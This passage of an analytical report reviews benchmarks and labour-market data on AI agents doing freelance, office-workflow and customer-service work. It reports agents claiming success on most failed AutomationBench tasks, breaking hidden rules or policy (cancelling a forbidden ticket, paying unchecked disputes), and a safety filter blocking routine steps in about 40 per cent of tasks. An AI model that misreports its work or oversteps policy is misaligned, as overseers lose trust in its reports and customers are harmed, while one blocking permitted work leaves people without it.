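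For a company, the AI judge's error matters more than the benchmark's ranking. If a firm let an AI reviewer approve GPT-5.5's work on projects like these, the reviewer would pass about 18 in every 100, but a client would accept only about 6. Even if those 18 included every acceptable project, two-thirds of the approved work would be unacceptable. Architecture and animation have no equivalent of software's automatic tests, so a person still has to check the work.

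### Longer projects are not harder

The Center also tested whether METR's time horizon, which uses the time a person needs as a measure of difficulty, works for freelance projects. It grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and compared the agents' success rates. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

With so few successes, a gentle decline in the success rate as projects get longer could have gone unnoticed, but a decline as steep as the one in software would have been visible. On the curve fitted to METR's tasks in 2025, a model that completed 40 per cent of two-hour tasks would complete only about 4 per cent of 50-hour tasks. The freelancers reported their own hours, which adds some noise, but Brand and Burnham note that the hours correlate well with the fees.

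A likely explanation is that people and agents spend their time on different things. In programming, a longer task usually contains more decisions that depend on one another, and each is a chance to go wrong. In multimedia work, Brand and Burnham observe from the public examples that people spend the hours largely on fiddly details. An illustrator may need a day to draw what an image generator makes in a minute, so the illustrator's hours are a poor guide to the n in p^n, the number of steps the agent has to get right. The Center also gives examples of tasks that a skilled person does quickly but agents fail, such as transcribing music or trying out a game that runs in real time.

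Both require the agent to perceive something as it happens. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty in the first round, where many agents failed because they could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. So a manager who gives an agent the shortest jobs could easily choose the wrong ones. It would be more useful to ask whether the agent can see or hear its own mistakes.

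Task length may still matter if you measure it in steps instead of hours. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) divided the records of agents' runs into meaningful steps, such as changing a document's layout, rather than individual clicks. Success fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, where agents did best. They argue that the time a person takes depends on that person's ability as well as the task's difficulty. Their step count has a similar flaw, because it is based on what the agents did, and a struggling agent may take more steps.

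### What a complete brief leaves out

In all three tests, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Clients usually revise their requests, either because they change their minds when they see a draft or because they realize they left something out. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply everything the task requires. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer, who usually knows little about the client's business, but much less so for an employee. None of the tests includes a company's policies or strategy, and their developers removed personal and confidential details from the data, which may have made it simpler.

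For these reasons, Brand and Burnham think AI agents with near-perfect scores would change how people work without replacing whole jobs. Professionals would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers now do.

Talking with the client could sometimes help the agent, though. About a third of the first round's results were incomplete, and nearly a fifth had broken files. A client would notice an 8-second video at once and send it back. The automation rate doesn't count work that one such message would fix, so it is a poor measure of how useful the agent would be as an assistant.

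Epoch AI has tried to include more of the missing context by testing agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on jobs the institute does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which the agent has to gather background for itself. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, reached the standard the institute expects of an employee.

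The two results are consistent, because a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save its author hours and still be unfinished. Epoch is one small organisation with its own demanding standards, so the exact figure would not apply to an insurer or a wholesaler. But current models were doing work that Epoch needed, and they still fell short when they had to find the context themselves.

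### Which work the benchmarks cover

Across benchmarks, developers test agents mostly on a narrow range of work. Wang and colleagues collected 43 agent benchmarks, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, with 72,342 tasks in total. They had GPT-5 match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the occupations and activities in O*NET, the US database of jobs. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with GPT-5 about nine times in ten.

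The tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 per cent of American workers. Other fields get little attention, even when people in them work mostly on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The activities are just as lopsided. Many of the tasks involve finding information or operating a computer, and very few involve dealing with other people, though that is part of nearly every job. Though GDPval is fairly small, it covers more activities than any of the other 42 benchmarks and ties with one of them for the most fields. APEX-Agents, which includes corporate law, is not in the sample.

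Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to researchers choosing convenient tasks, which they can describe in a few sentences and grade automatically. Both properties also make work easier for an agent, so a typical benchmark score probably overstates what agents could do across the economy. Some of the deployment gap may therefore be an artefact of the tests. For example, it would not be surprising if companies had handed over less management work than coding scores suggest, because those scores contain almost no information about management.

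The imbalance may also sustain itself, because tasks that are easy to grade are the easiest to train models on. Wang and colleagues found that agents did well on self-contained activities, such as analysing something or producing a document, but struggled to locate information or coordinate with others.

### What has happened to freelance work

Upwork's records show what clients did once they had AI, which benchmarks don't measure. The effects were small at first. In the months after ChatGPT's release, writers received 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 per cent less a month, according to a study of 92,547 freelancers reported in TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*.

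In a much longer study, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. One reading is that a mediocre writer with a chatbot now produces work close to what a good writer used to produce, so clients see less reason to pay for the good writer.

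Counts of job postings show steeper falls. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), cites the data firm Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, by 32 per cent in writing, 27 per cent in IT and networking, and 20 per cent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market. These are raw counts, so a weak economy or a rival platform could explain some of the drop. But Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

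The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well inside that range, and the best agent at the time failed 96 per cent of the index's projects. Two differences help to reconcile this failure rate with the losses that Vollna counted. First, those losses were heaviest in writing, while the index consists mostly of visual and audio work, which is harder for agents. Second, a client can stop hiring a freelancer by using AI as an assistant and checking its work, without needing an agent that can finish the job alone. Someone who used to pay $100 for product descriptions can draft them with a chatbot, correct them and settle for something a little worse than a professional would write.

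OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, found that freelance projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other postings of the same type and month, but offered hourly rates only 1.5 per cent higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41 per cent more work in their first 90 days. Clients were therefore buying bigger projects at nearly the same hourly rate. The comparison can't show that AI made the projects bigger, since clients with ambitious plans may be more likely to mention AI. OpenAI and Upwork also both benefit from the impression that AI creates work.

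Upwork's other data are less encouraging for routine AI work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent. Freelancers who did AI work earned 34 per cent more an hour than those who did not, although they may have been better paid to begin with.

Freelance work can help show how much of the delay in adopting AI comes from organisations and how much from the limits of the models. A client on Upwork has no accounting system to connect and no department to reorganise, and can stop hiring overnight. If organisations were the main obstacle, this market should have changed much faster than companies have. It has changed noticeably, while more than 90 per cent of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment, so some of the delay inside companies probably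 is organisational. But a 7 per cent fall in the most exposed categories, more than three years after ChatGPT, is modest for buyers who face so few obstacles. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when the best agent could complete about one Remote Labor Index project in 24. The best agent can now complete one in five, and nobody has yet published a comparable study of what clients have done since.

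## Office workflows that cross several applications

Much office work ends with changes to records in several programs, such as a new status in a customer database, a message to the right team and an entry in a calendar. A mistake in one of them can go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a freelancer's client can usually open the finished file and judge it. In April 2026 Zapier, which sells software that automates work across business applications, released a test of such workflows. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported that even the best models completed fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks. The best model now completes more than half.

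### What AutomationBench tests

The test simulates small companies, drawing on 47 applications that include Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack and Salesforce. Its tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. The agent receives one instruction and can't ask questions. It has one tool that searches descriptions of about 500 API operations by keyword and returns the five closest matches, and another that runs the operation it chooses. The agent must work out which application holds the information, find and follow the company's rules, and ignore records that are outdated or only look right. A program then checks the data in every application, without considering the agent's own account of what it did.

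Shepard and Salimans took patterns of work from customers' complaints about Zapier's agents and used language models to turn them into tasks. They made the easier tasks harder by hiding key facts, adding irrelevant records and giving wrong entries names similar to the right ones. Scores at launch were therefore low partly by design, and the average office task is probably easier.

Zapier first built AutomationBench to choose models for its own products, according to its *Introducing AutomationBench*, so it had a reason to measure them accurately. But Zapier also sells an alternative to ordinary APIs, so it benefits if agents struggle with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6 per cent on the test with ordinary APIs and 12.8 per cent with Zapier's own tools.

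### One deal and six checks

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which a company has just closed its platform deal with Meridian Corp. The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. It also has to look up the customer's tier in a spreadsheet, convert the price to dollars if necessary and check for serious support problems.

The database contains three customers whose names begin with "Meridian", each with a platform deal. The right deal is worth €120,000. The exchange rate in the sheet is 1.10 dollars to the euro on 10 January and 1.30 on 25 January, so the current price is $156,000. Meridian Corp was a mid-market customer in December, but a row from 12 January lists it as an enterprise customer. According to an email in the inbox, the executive team should get the news about enterprise customers, and so should the support-escalation team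 if the customer has an urgent open case. Meridian Corp has such a case, but it is recorded under its parent company.

The program makes six checks. The right deal must have the status "Closed Won". The executive team and the escalation team must each have received an email with the deal's name, the dollar amount and the tier. Three other mailboxes must have received no notice, so an agent that emails everyone fails. An agent that used the older exchange rate would write $132,000 and score zero. An agent that did everything except look at the parent company would also score zero.

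This strictness makes sense for a price or an address, because a nearly correct one is still wrong. It is less reasonable for wording, because the program checks for exact text and can reject a message that any colleague would have understood.

### What agents lacked in April

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 9.9 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 1.5 per cent. Shepard and Salimans also varied how much help the models received.

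| What Haiku 4.5 received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary APIs to search through | 1.5% |
| Zapier's tools to search through | 2.0% |
| Only the Zapier tools that the task required | 3.8% |
| A hint sheet for each task | About 80 to 100% |
| Simpler tasks with explicit instructions | 97% |

Haiku could carry out almost every step when given the hint sheets, which named the operations to call and gave clues about what to enter, but not the actual values. Giving it exactly the right tools, so that it didn't have to choose among hundreds of operations, barely helped. Its main problem was working out which records to consult and which changes to make.

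A company could write such directions once for a workflow it repeats hundreds of times, but writing them for a one-off request would mean doing much of the job first. The result fits the view that the nature of the work limits automation, because the same model succeeded or failed depending on how fully someone had specified the task.

Agents without hints often gave up when a search found nothing. They also assumed that information was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet, and reported that they had finished a list after processing only part of it. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72 per cent of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 per cent. Opus completed about one task in ten correctly, so if it also reported success whenever it succeeded, only about 13 per cent of those reports were true. Its reports were therefore almost useless as a check, and a person would have had to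 look through every application to find the tasks it got right.

### The rise to 56 per cent

Since then, better models have closed much of the gap without hints. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's latest model on 18 November. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google reports that the model completes 56.3 per cent of AutomationBench, the highest score so far. Zapier lists the best score in each department as 68 per cent in both marketing and operations, 65 in finance, 59 in sales, 46 in support and 43 in human resources. These average about 58 per cent, so one model now does nearly as well as using the best model for each department.

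Zapier has revised the test since April, and corrections to faulty tasks may explain a little of the rise. A separate set of runs suggests most of the rise is real. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran 657 of the private tasks with a more lenient score, which gives credit for each objective an agent completes without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5 led at that time with 48.6 per cent. Gemini 4 Neon now leads Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3 per cent, and it completes about 94 per cent of the objectives if rule-breaking is ignored.

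These figures give a breakdown of Neon's results. Neon passed 56 per cent of tasks outright. If a task gets no credit when the agent breaks a rule, Neon broke one in about 16 per cent of tasks. In the remaining 28 per cent or so, it broke no rules but missed, on average, a little under a fifth of the objectives. The two sets of runs may have used different settings, so the split is approximate.

The agents of late 2026 therefore find most of the information and make most of the changes, which April's agents did not. They still leave tasks unfinished or do something forbidden too often to work unchecked. Someone who knows a task is unfinished can complete it later, but nobody can recall an email sent to the wrong team. If current models claim success when they fail as often as April's models did, roughly six in ten of their claims of success are true, which is a large improvement but not enough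 to replace a check.

Safety filters are a further obstacle. Claude Fable 5.1's filter blocked steps in about 40 per cent of the tasks, and another model, Claude Opus 5, had to do them instead. Zapier reports a combined score of 31.4 per cent for the two models. A company that used only Fable 5.1 would have had many routine workflows blocked, however capable the model was.

### Changes that the software makes by itself

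AutomationBench simulates each application with a small database, and Shepard and Salimans warn that these simulations may not behave like the real products. In real business software, one change often triggers others. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *World of Workflows*, using a copy of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, support requests and other internal services. The copy had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which the agents could not see.

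In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, so the system lowers the employee's clearance by one level. This triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment the employee is no longer cleared to have. The agent receives only messages that its assignments succeeded. In another example, a single update led to 88 recorded changes across four database tables.

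Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks of about 13 steps each. In one condition, the agents received the software's usual replies. In the other, they also received a log of every database change, including those the hidden workflows made.

| Model | Reached the goal, usual replies | Reached it without breaking a rule, usual replies | Reached it without breaking a rule, with change log |
|---|---|---|---|
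| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

With the usual replies, the agents broke a rule in most of the tasks they otherwise completed. A test that checked only for the requested change would have missed these violations. The log helped every model and raised the number of tasks Sonnet 4.5 completed successfully from 2 to 15, so missing information caused many of the violations. But even Sonnet 4.5 failed 70 per cent of the tasks with the log, which means that it often could not use the information in the log.

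Asking an agent to check its own work would help little here, because the reply it would check indicates that nothing is wrong. Companies often can't supply a full log, because logging is expensive and slow and may require special permissions. They could instead have the software block forbidden changes. Gupta and colleagues respond that such safeguards are costly to build and that many rules are temporary or apply only in some cases.

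They also had models predict which database entries an action would change, and even the strongest model almost never predicted the full set. Nearly three-quarters of the errors came from confusing a readable name with the record's unique identifier. Two weaker models made the same mistake with the recalled product in Ritchie and colleagues' computer-parts shop.

Experts designed many of the tasks as traps, so the violation rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. All four models date from the autumn of 2025, and current ones may well be better at using a log, but they still cannot detect a change that the software doesn't report. A new employee would get the same success messages and could easily make the same mistake, but would probably learn about the hidden rules from a colleague.

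### Three ways into the same software

An agent can reach a business system through the screens that people use, through tools prepared for it, or by writing its own commands to the system's API. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares these three methods on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab (software project management) and ERPNext (accounts, stock and other business records). The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed and its average cost per task.

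| Model | Prepared tools | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% ($0.51) | 72% ($3.29) | 73% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% ($0.58) | 80% ($3.97) | 79% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% ($0.23) | 73% ($0.43) | 74% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% ($0.11) | 69% ($0.69) | 78% ($0.09) |

Agents using the prepared tools did badly because the tools didn't cover enough of the work. One such agent, asked to order an iPad from a company catalogue, found the item but had no tool for placing the order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. An agent using the command line made several formatting errors and called addresses that did not exist, but it corrected its mistakes and completed the order. Having more tools did not solve the problem, since agents with prepared tools came closest to the other two methods on ERPNext, where they had seven general tools, and did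 worst on ServiceNow, where they had 83 narrow ones. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the narrow tools with a single general tool that could make any API call, most of the gap disappeared.

AutomationBench seems to show the opposite, because a model scored higher there when given only a few tools. But people who already knew the answer had chosen exactly the tools each task required. Companies that prepare tools in advance will leave some out, although they may have good reason to, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

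Agents that used the screen succeeded about as often as those that used the command line, but they usually cost several times as much because the model had to read a whole page at every step. The screen worked better for a few tasks. In ServiceNow, for example, an administrator can temporarily act as another user. Command-line agents found what seemed to be the right operation and got a success message, but nothing happened because the feature depends on data in the browser. The screen agent did it in two clicks. With Sonnet 4.6, choosing the better method for every ServiceNow task would have raised the success rate from about 73 per cent to 89 per cent. When the same model could choose between the two methods itself, it did no better than with one.

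Command-line agents could also learn from experience. Bechard and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 keep notes as it worked, most of them about pitfalls such as a setting in ERPNext that meant the opposite of what its name suggested. The notes raised success by about 3 percentage points on ServiceNow and 5 on ERPNext, and cut the cost per task on ServiceNow by 44 per cent. They made little difference on GitLab, which the model already knew well. Companies may therefore get more from such notes in unusual or heavily customised systems.

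Access alone does not explain the low scores on AutomationBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked through APIs in both benchmarks, but it completed 78 per cent of Bechard and colleagues' tasks at the command line and only 9.6 per cent of AutomationBench's. Bechard and colleagues describe their tasks as simple because most require only a handful of calls to one system. AutomationBench adds rules, misleading records and several applications at once, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of each.

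Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow, which benefits if agents can operate its software directly. Their grading also checked only for the requested change. They reviewed every request that altered data and found few unintended ones, but that review would not catch a change the software made automatically.

### Longer tasks within one department

If agents fail mainly because the work crosses departments, they should do well on work within one department. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027; released in November 2026 ahead of a conference) tested this with 420 tasks in a simulated company of 75 people. Each task uses the company's staff directory and the records of a single department, such as finance, procurement or legal affairs.

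The tasks have three levels of difficulty. The easiest have one direct aim. At the middle level, later actions depend on earlier results. For example, the agent must find the head of the design department, look up that person's main email account and turn on an out-of-office message. The hardest tasks combine several demands, such as filtering records, acting only if a condition holds and checking the result. Liu and colleagues tested 124 combinations of model, scaffold and interface.

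| Level | Average number of calls in the sample solution | Median success |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.5 | 84% |
| Middle | 3.3 | 72% |
| Hardest | 7.7 | 57% |

All 124 combinations did best on the easiest level, so much of the difficulty arises before any work crosses a departmental boundary. If every call were as reliable as in the easiest tasks and errors were independent, p^n would predict success of about 68 per cent at the middle level and 41 per cent at the hardest, but success fell more slowly than that. Wan and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on their chains of subtasks. The harder tasks here also had longer instructions and required longer answers, so the number of calls only partly explains the fall in success.

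Liu and colleagues also compared agents that could see the full list of 135 to 198 functions with agents that had to search for them. Searching scored higher in 30 of 50 matched pairs, lower in 19 and the same in one, with a median gain of about one percentage point. The task selection slightly favoured searching, so this is close to no difference. The result is consistent with Haiku's results on AutomationBench, where finding the right tool was a small part of the problem.

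The choice of scaffold mattered more. When the same model ran in five scaffolds with the same interface, its best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 percentage points, and in one case by 15.4. A company could reject a good model because it tested the model in the wrong scaffold. The ten models that Liu and colleagues tested in every arrangement were all Chinese, and the requests were in Chinese, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best American models would perform.

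### Requests from a real office

Simulated tasks can omit what makes real requests difficult. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead built *EnterpriseClawBench* from requests that employees of an AI startup made to an agent between March and May 2026. They recovered 5,291 requests with their files and kept 852 that an agent could repeat in isolation. Fixed rules check basic requirements, such as whether the agent delivered a file that opens, and a language model scores the quality of the work.

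The best combination, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, scored 0.663 out of 1 on 120 tasks that people had checked. This is a quality score, not the share of tasks completed. Agents wrote clearly and stayed on the subject, but were weaker at basing their work on the facts. They often failed to find the key information in large files or lost it during a long run. They scored lower on marketing and finance tasks, perhaps because these depended on the company's own conventions, which models are unlikely to have seen in training.

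A cautious scaffold could also lower the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three scaffolds but 0.458 in Hermes. Hermes more often required approval before the model could run scripts, and it cut off long records of earlier work, so some sessions ended without a finished file. Companies may want such approvals, but the agent can't finish the job if nobody is there to give them.

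The scores for visual work, such as slides and spreadsheets, are much less reliable than those for text. Zhong and colleagues compared the AI judge's rankings with people's on 24 pieces of each kind. The rankings were similar for text but slightly negatively correlated for visual work. AI judges were also unreliable on design projects in the Remote Labor Index, but they were too generous, whereas the judge in this study was stricter than people.

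Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, found the same difficulty with files on a larger scale. They built the workspaces of five employees of an internet company, with 20,476 files in total, and wrote 388 tasks that require an agent to combine several files and choose the right version. The best agent met about 60 per cent of the criteria, compared with 80.7 per cent for people working with AI tools, so its gap is about 20 points when measured against people rather than a perfect score. Agents had most trouble with mixed file types and with tracing how one version of a file led to another. Both tests date from the first half of 2026, and models released since then have probably narrowed the gap.

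### How closely the tests resemble companies

Earlier tests of office work required less of agents than newer ones do. CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 test based on customer records, let agents read the records but not change them, according to Gupta and colleagues. TheAgentCompany, a 2024 test set in a simulated firm, required agents to act, and Tang and colleagues cite a completion rate of 24 to 30 per cent for the best agents. The newer tests add more applications, files and hidden rules, but each still leaves out part of a real company.

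| Test | Software and data | Source of the tasks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Simulated applications | Zapier customers' complaints, rewritten by models | Logins, and colleagues to ask |
| World of Workflows | Real ServiceNow, invented data | Experts | Work across other companies' software |
| Bechard and colleagues | Three real systems, test data | Two earlier tests and new tasks | Work that spans several systems |
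| OfficePrism | Simulated company of 75 | A model, then human reviewers | Work that spans departments |
| EnterpriseClawBench | Real files | Requests at one startup | Follow-up questions, live systems |

Even the real requests are a selected sample. Employees had already chosen to give them to an agent, and Zhong and colleagues then dropped about five in six, including those that made no sense outside the original conversation. Both steps probably removed the work that is hardest to hand over.

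AutomationBench is harder than ordinary work in that a real sales team seldom has three nearly identical customers, two outdated spreadsheets and a hidden support case in the same deal. But it is easier in that every fact the agent needs is somewhere in the simulated company, and every task has one correct result. In the dispute over seven chairs, someone may have ordered the extra two by telephone, and no search of the company's applications would find that order. An agent that could ask the person who made the call might do better in a real office than its score suggests, if that person answered. Before an agent can do any of this, someone has to connect it to the company's systems and decide what it may change. The people who ran these tests had already done that.

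## Customer service: Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

In customer service, an agent can ask for missing information because the customer is in the conversation. The same requests arrive thousands of times a day, and written rules cover many of them. Companies therefore gave this work to AI early and announced large results. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 people, but a year later it was hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot and reversed the decision within weeks. The software company Salesforce reduced its support staff by about 4,000 and did not bring them back.

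### Four kinds of request

Requests that arrive through the same chat window can differ a great deal in structure.

| Request | What the agent must know | What changes in the systems | Who notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question, such as how to return an item | The published rules, and sometimes the status of an order | Nothing | The customer, but perhaps too late |
| Account change, such as cancelling a booking | Who the customer is and which rules apply to that account | One or more records | The customer, often at the next bill or delivery |
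| Dispute, such as a charge for goods that never came | Evidence from the customer, the seller and the delivery firm | Payments, credits and the status of the case | Whoever loses money, or an auditor |
| Distressed or unusual customer | What the person needs, which may differ from what they ask | Possibly several systems, with someone's approval | The customer, who may complain or simply leave |

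Account changes can be harder than they look. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank in which a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead.

In two more of the bank's tasks, the correct action depends on whether a dispute is still open. In the first, a customer wants a higher credit limit and also wants to dispute a transaction. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In the second, the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking, although the system had just shown them that a dispute was still under review.

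Written rules help least with distressed or unusual customers. A bereaved customer may ask a routine question about how to close an account but also need help with a joint loan they haven't mentioned. An AI agent could answer the question correctly without addressing the loan, which is the larger problem.

### Why conversations are a poor measure of work

Suppose a support desk gets 100 requests (the numbers are invented). Eighty are routine and take a person 4 minutes each, and 20 are disputes that take 24 minutes. Staff spend 320 minutes on the routine requests and 480 on the disputes. An AI agent that resolves every routine request handles 80 per cent of the requests but only 40 per cent of the work. A manager who cut the staff by 80 per cent would be left with only a third of the people the desk still needed.

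The AI saves even less work when it has to escalate conversations to a person. If it escalates a quarter of the routine requests, it takes part in 80 conversations, resolves 60 and removes 30 per cent of the work. Even that is optimistic, because the person taking over has to read what the customer and the AI have already said, and the customer may be annoyed by then.

A company can honestly report any of these numbers, but the first sounds much better than the last. Resolutions are also hard to count, because a customer who gives up looks the same as one whose problem is solved unless the company checks whether the customer comes back.

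### How tau-bench tests a service agent

Simulated tests avoid this difficulty because the correct outcome is known in advance. The best-known is *τ-bench* (tau, for tool, agent and user), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. The first version had 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

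In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database and mention both figures. The score is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

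score = (database is correct) × (customer received the required information)

The instructions also describe Davis as sad and in debt, but the program does not grade how the agent responds to that. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation and still pass.

A business needs an agent that succeeds every time someone makes the same request. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If an agent tries each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

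pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task. There are 28 ways to choose two attempts, and in 15 of them both succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent. For four attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21 per cent. Programming tests often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For this agent, pass@2 would be 96 per cent. Pass@k makes sense when a program can pick out the working version, but a customer usually sees only one attempt.

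In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25 per cent. If every task had had the same 61 per cent chance, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent. The model must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others. A company could give it the tasks it handles dependably, if the company could identify them in advance.

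In one task from the airline test, a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy ticket, which the policy forbids because the booking is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that sells access to many models, describes two attempts at the same task by GPT-4o mini, a small older model. The model correctly refused in one attempt, but in the other it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

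### Scores in late 2026

Sierra and others have since added more kinds of work. In the telecom test, the agent must guide customers through repairs on their own phones. The banking test has 97 tasks and 698 documents, which the agent must search to find the relevant rules and even some of its tools. The current scores come from OpenRouter, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* and Sierra's *τ-voice*, which runs 278 of the existing tasks as spoken calls.

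| Test | Best score, one attempt | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter |
| Voice (April 2026) | 67% | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Sierra |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |

The airline score probably reflects the limits of both the test and the models. On OpenRouter's leaderboard, 39 entries score between 75 and 80 per cent, including some that cost about a cent per task. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the original still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer. The grader can also be too literal. It fails an agent that tells the customer "$23,552.50" when the required figure is 23553.

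Other features make the test too easy. In tasks where the right response is to refuse, an agent passes if it changes nothing, even if it immediately transfers the customer to a person. At a real support desk, each transfer costs money. Scores are also hard to compare because set-ups differ. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model 60.3 per cent, well below the older GPT-5.1's score on OpenRouter.

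The banking test best shows why agents fail. In March 2026 Shi and colleagues found that the best agent completed 25.5 per cent of the test's tasks. When they gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose to 39.7 per cent, so finding the information was only part of the difficulty. Agents also had to combine rules from different documents, and they often guessed what a vague request meant instead of asking. In about 23 per cent of failures, the agent searched badly or made an unwarranted assumption.

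The best pass^4 in that study was 13.4 per cent, a little over half of the same agent's score on one attempt. If the score of today's best agent fell by a similar proportion, it would complete roughly three in ten banking tasks in all four attempts. That would be too unreliable for a bank to let it handle these requests unchecked, although single-attempt scores have doubled since March.

Real customers may be harder than simulated ones. Shi and colleagues found that the simulated customer made a serious mistake in only 4 of 194 conversations, but they concede that it doesn't reproduce the range of expertise, dialect and unclear writing among real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests.

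### Klarna: the work of 700 people

Klarna reported that in its first month, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million benefit.

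These are all company claims, and they are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for roughly 2,600 people. Seven hundred people would have about three minutes per conversation. Staff may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. Many of the assistant's conversations may also have been very short, or ended with a transfer to a person. One user quoted by Fortune (2025) said the bot recited the documentation accurately, then acted "basically as a filter" on the way to human support.

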